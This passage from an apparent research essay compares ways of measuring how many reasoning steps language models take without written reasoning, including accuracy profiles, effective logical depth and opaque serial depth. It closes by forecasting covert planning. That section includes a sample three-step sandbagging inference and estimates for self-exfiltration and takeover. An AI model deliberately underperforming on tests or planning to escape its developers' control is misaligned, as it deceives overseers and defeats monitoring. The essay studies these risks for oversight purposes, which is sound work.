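A tester could publish accuracy at every length for several families instead of a single number. For example, GPT-5.4 was tested on star graphs with three examples in its prompt and scored on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the different numbers of branches, it scored at least 0.98 at four steps, 0.70 to 0.92 at five, and 0.36 to 0.76 at six. The count is four if the model must score at least 0.9 for every number of branches and five if it must score at least 0.5, whereas the published test gives seven.

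A profile also shows differences between models with the same count. GPT-4o after fine-tuning and GPT-5.4 without examples both have a count of five. At five steps, GPT-4o scored at least 0.96 with two, three, five and ten branches, while GPT-5.4 scored between 0.28 and 0.54. With four branches, however, GPT-4o did no better than guessing and GPT-5.4 scored 0.51. Anyone who wanted a single ranking would still have to decide how to weigh these results, but the profile would make that choice visible.

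Reporting a profile across families is the most useful of the repairs and takes the least extra work, because testers already have the data. It doesn't make a hop equal to a shuffle. Testers also still have to decide which families to include, and a profile made up of recalled facts and graphs would reveal little about planning around other people's reactions.

#### A fixed reference solver

Another option is to choose one reference model, tell it how briefly to write, and count the lines or tokens it needs on every task. All counts would then share a unit, but this wouldn't fix the comparison between Astra and Pythia, because equal amounts of writing can stand for very unequal amounts of silent work. The reference model would probably write about a hundred lines for a hundred shuffles and about four for four lookups, so the small model's count would again be 25 times higher.

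The reference model may also write unnecessary lines. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that leaves these out, called effective logical depth. They delete one step at a time, record how often a right answer becomes wrong, and add up these rates. Suppose a chain has ten lines, and deleting each of the first two on its own spoils the answer half the time, while deleting any other line never does. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the ten lines count as one step.

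The total depends heavily on what the model may do after the deletion. Wang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. When the model only had to read off the answer from the remaining lines, it stayed nearly perfect even without the opening steps. When it had to solve the problem again from the shortened solution, its accuracy fell markedly. The same solution therefore has very few necessary steps under the first procedure and more under the second. Wang and colleagues intend this, and describe the measure as a property of the test procedure, not of the model's internal reasoning.

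A reference solver would still help within one family, because the unit wouldn't change whenever a new model wrote more briefly. But testers would need to keep the same model available for years, and the solver would give no count for problems it can't solve.

#### Serial steps only

Counting only serial steps would stop parallel computation from inflating the count. Opaque serial depth, defined by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, counts these steps for a whole architecture. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers can calculate it before training.

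*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an upper bound of 21,235 serial operations for Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, with a text of 256,000 tokens. This number is on a very different scale from the counts in the table. If a model of that depth could follow four recalled facts, it would have about 5,300 operations available for each, but the bound doesn't show whether a lookup needs that many or only a few hundred.

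Papers also differ on what counts as an elementary operation. Sheffield and colleagues state that no open-weight reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, which conflicts with the figure of 21,235. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow operations on two numbers only if grouping doesn't affect the result, as in addition, while Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values. The higher figure also comes from a program that calculates upper bounds, which may be loose. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

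The total also depends on human judgement. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Gemma 4, drafts text and then revises it over up to 48 passes. If people can understand the intermediate drafts, the bound is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B. If they can't, the depth is up to about 48 times as large, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes.

Sheffield and colleagues also consider the same depth more worrying in some models than in others. They regard the high depth of Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, as a real concern for monitoring. They attribute the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, to a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long series of very small calculations.

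Depth is also a poor guide to how many written steps a model can replace. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies models that search a graph by writing down one node at a time and turning back at dead ends. It gives computer-checked proofs that, with suitable weights, a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead before it chooses the next node. Six layers allow 9 links and nine layers allow 65, so 50% more layers give about seven times the look-ahead. Training may produce a much shorter look-ahead, as it did in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*.

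The same doubling casts doubt on the count for star graphs. Xu and colleagues argue that tracing a branch of *m* nodes back from its end takes exactly *m* serial steps, but a model that merged neighbouring pairs could in principle trace a branch of eight nodes in about three rounds. The attention patterns of their small transformer suggest that it traces the branch in order, but they couldn't inspect GPT-5.4's attention patterns.

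To count the serial steps behind a particular answer, researchers would have to find out which method the model used, as Li, Guo and Andreas did for shuffles. That requires access to the model's internal states and a new analysis for every task. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that depth has limits and recommend using it alongside tests of what models can do without written reasoning.

### Forecasting covert planning

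Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would take about zero to three hops. He guesses a moderate to high number for sandbagging that people couldn't detect even with many techniques. He expects that a model would need a lot of hops to copy itself out of its developers' control or to take over. He says he can't be very specific because he doesn't know how to do those things. He also describes his test questions as unrealistic and useful mainly for building intuition.

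Compared with Astra's four or five hops, these guesses suggest that a single pass could manage simple sandbagging. This part of the forecast doesn't need an exact unit, because three planning steps would fit into four and a half hops if each were no larger than one and a half of Subramani's lookups, and a behaviour that takes zero steps would fit whatever the size of a step. The rest of the forecast is much weaker, because "a lot" of hops gives no number to compare with, and nobody knows whether a step in planning an escape is larger or smaller than a lookup about an airport.

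A step in a misaligned model's reasoning may be smaller than a step in Greenblatt's test because, as he pointed out, the facts such a model needs will be much more closely associated. For example, an invented chain for simple sandbagging has three inferences: this looks like a test of dangerous abilities, developers restrict models that do well on such tests, and a wrong answer would avoid the restriction. Many texts about AI contain all three together, so a model might go from the first to the last without working through the middle, as Astra may have done on Subramani's chain of common associations.

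Other considerations point the opposite way. A plan to escape has to allow for how people will respond, and a model can't recall those responses as fixed facts. It may also have had little training in such planning. Xu and colleagues are also more reassuring. Based on their star graph results, they expect that models will have to write down their reasoning on complex tasks. In the main text, they make this conditional on other kinds of reasoning having similar limits. In an appendix, they go further and say their results confirm that writing reasoning out is "a fundamental necessity".

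The stronger claim holds only if a step on a star graph is no harder to learn than a step in real planning, which Frydenlund disputes. Even if models have to write out long plans, we can't tell from a count of five, seven or eight nodes how long a plan must be before they have to write it out.

The relevant success rate also depends on the behaviour. Astra answered Subramani's five-lookup question correctly 20% of the time. If a harmful plan worked that often and failed attempts left no sign, five independent attempts would give about a 67% chance of at least one success, so the count at a 50% threshold would be too low. If a single failure would expose the model, it would need a far more reliable plan. At a 90% threshold, Astra's count on the same family of questions is two.
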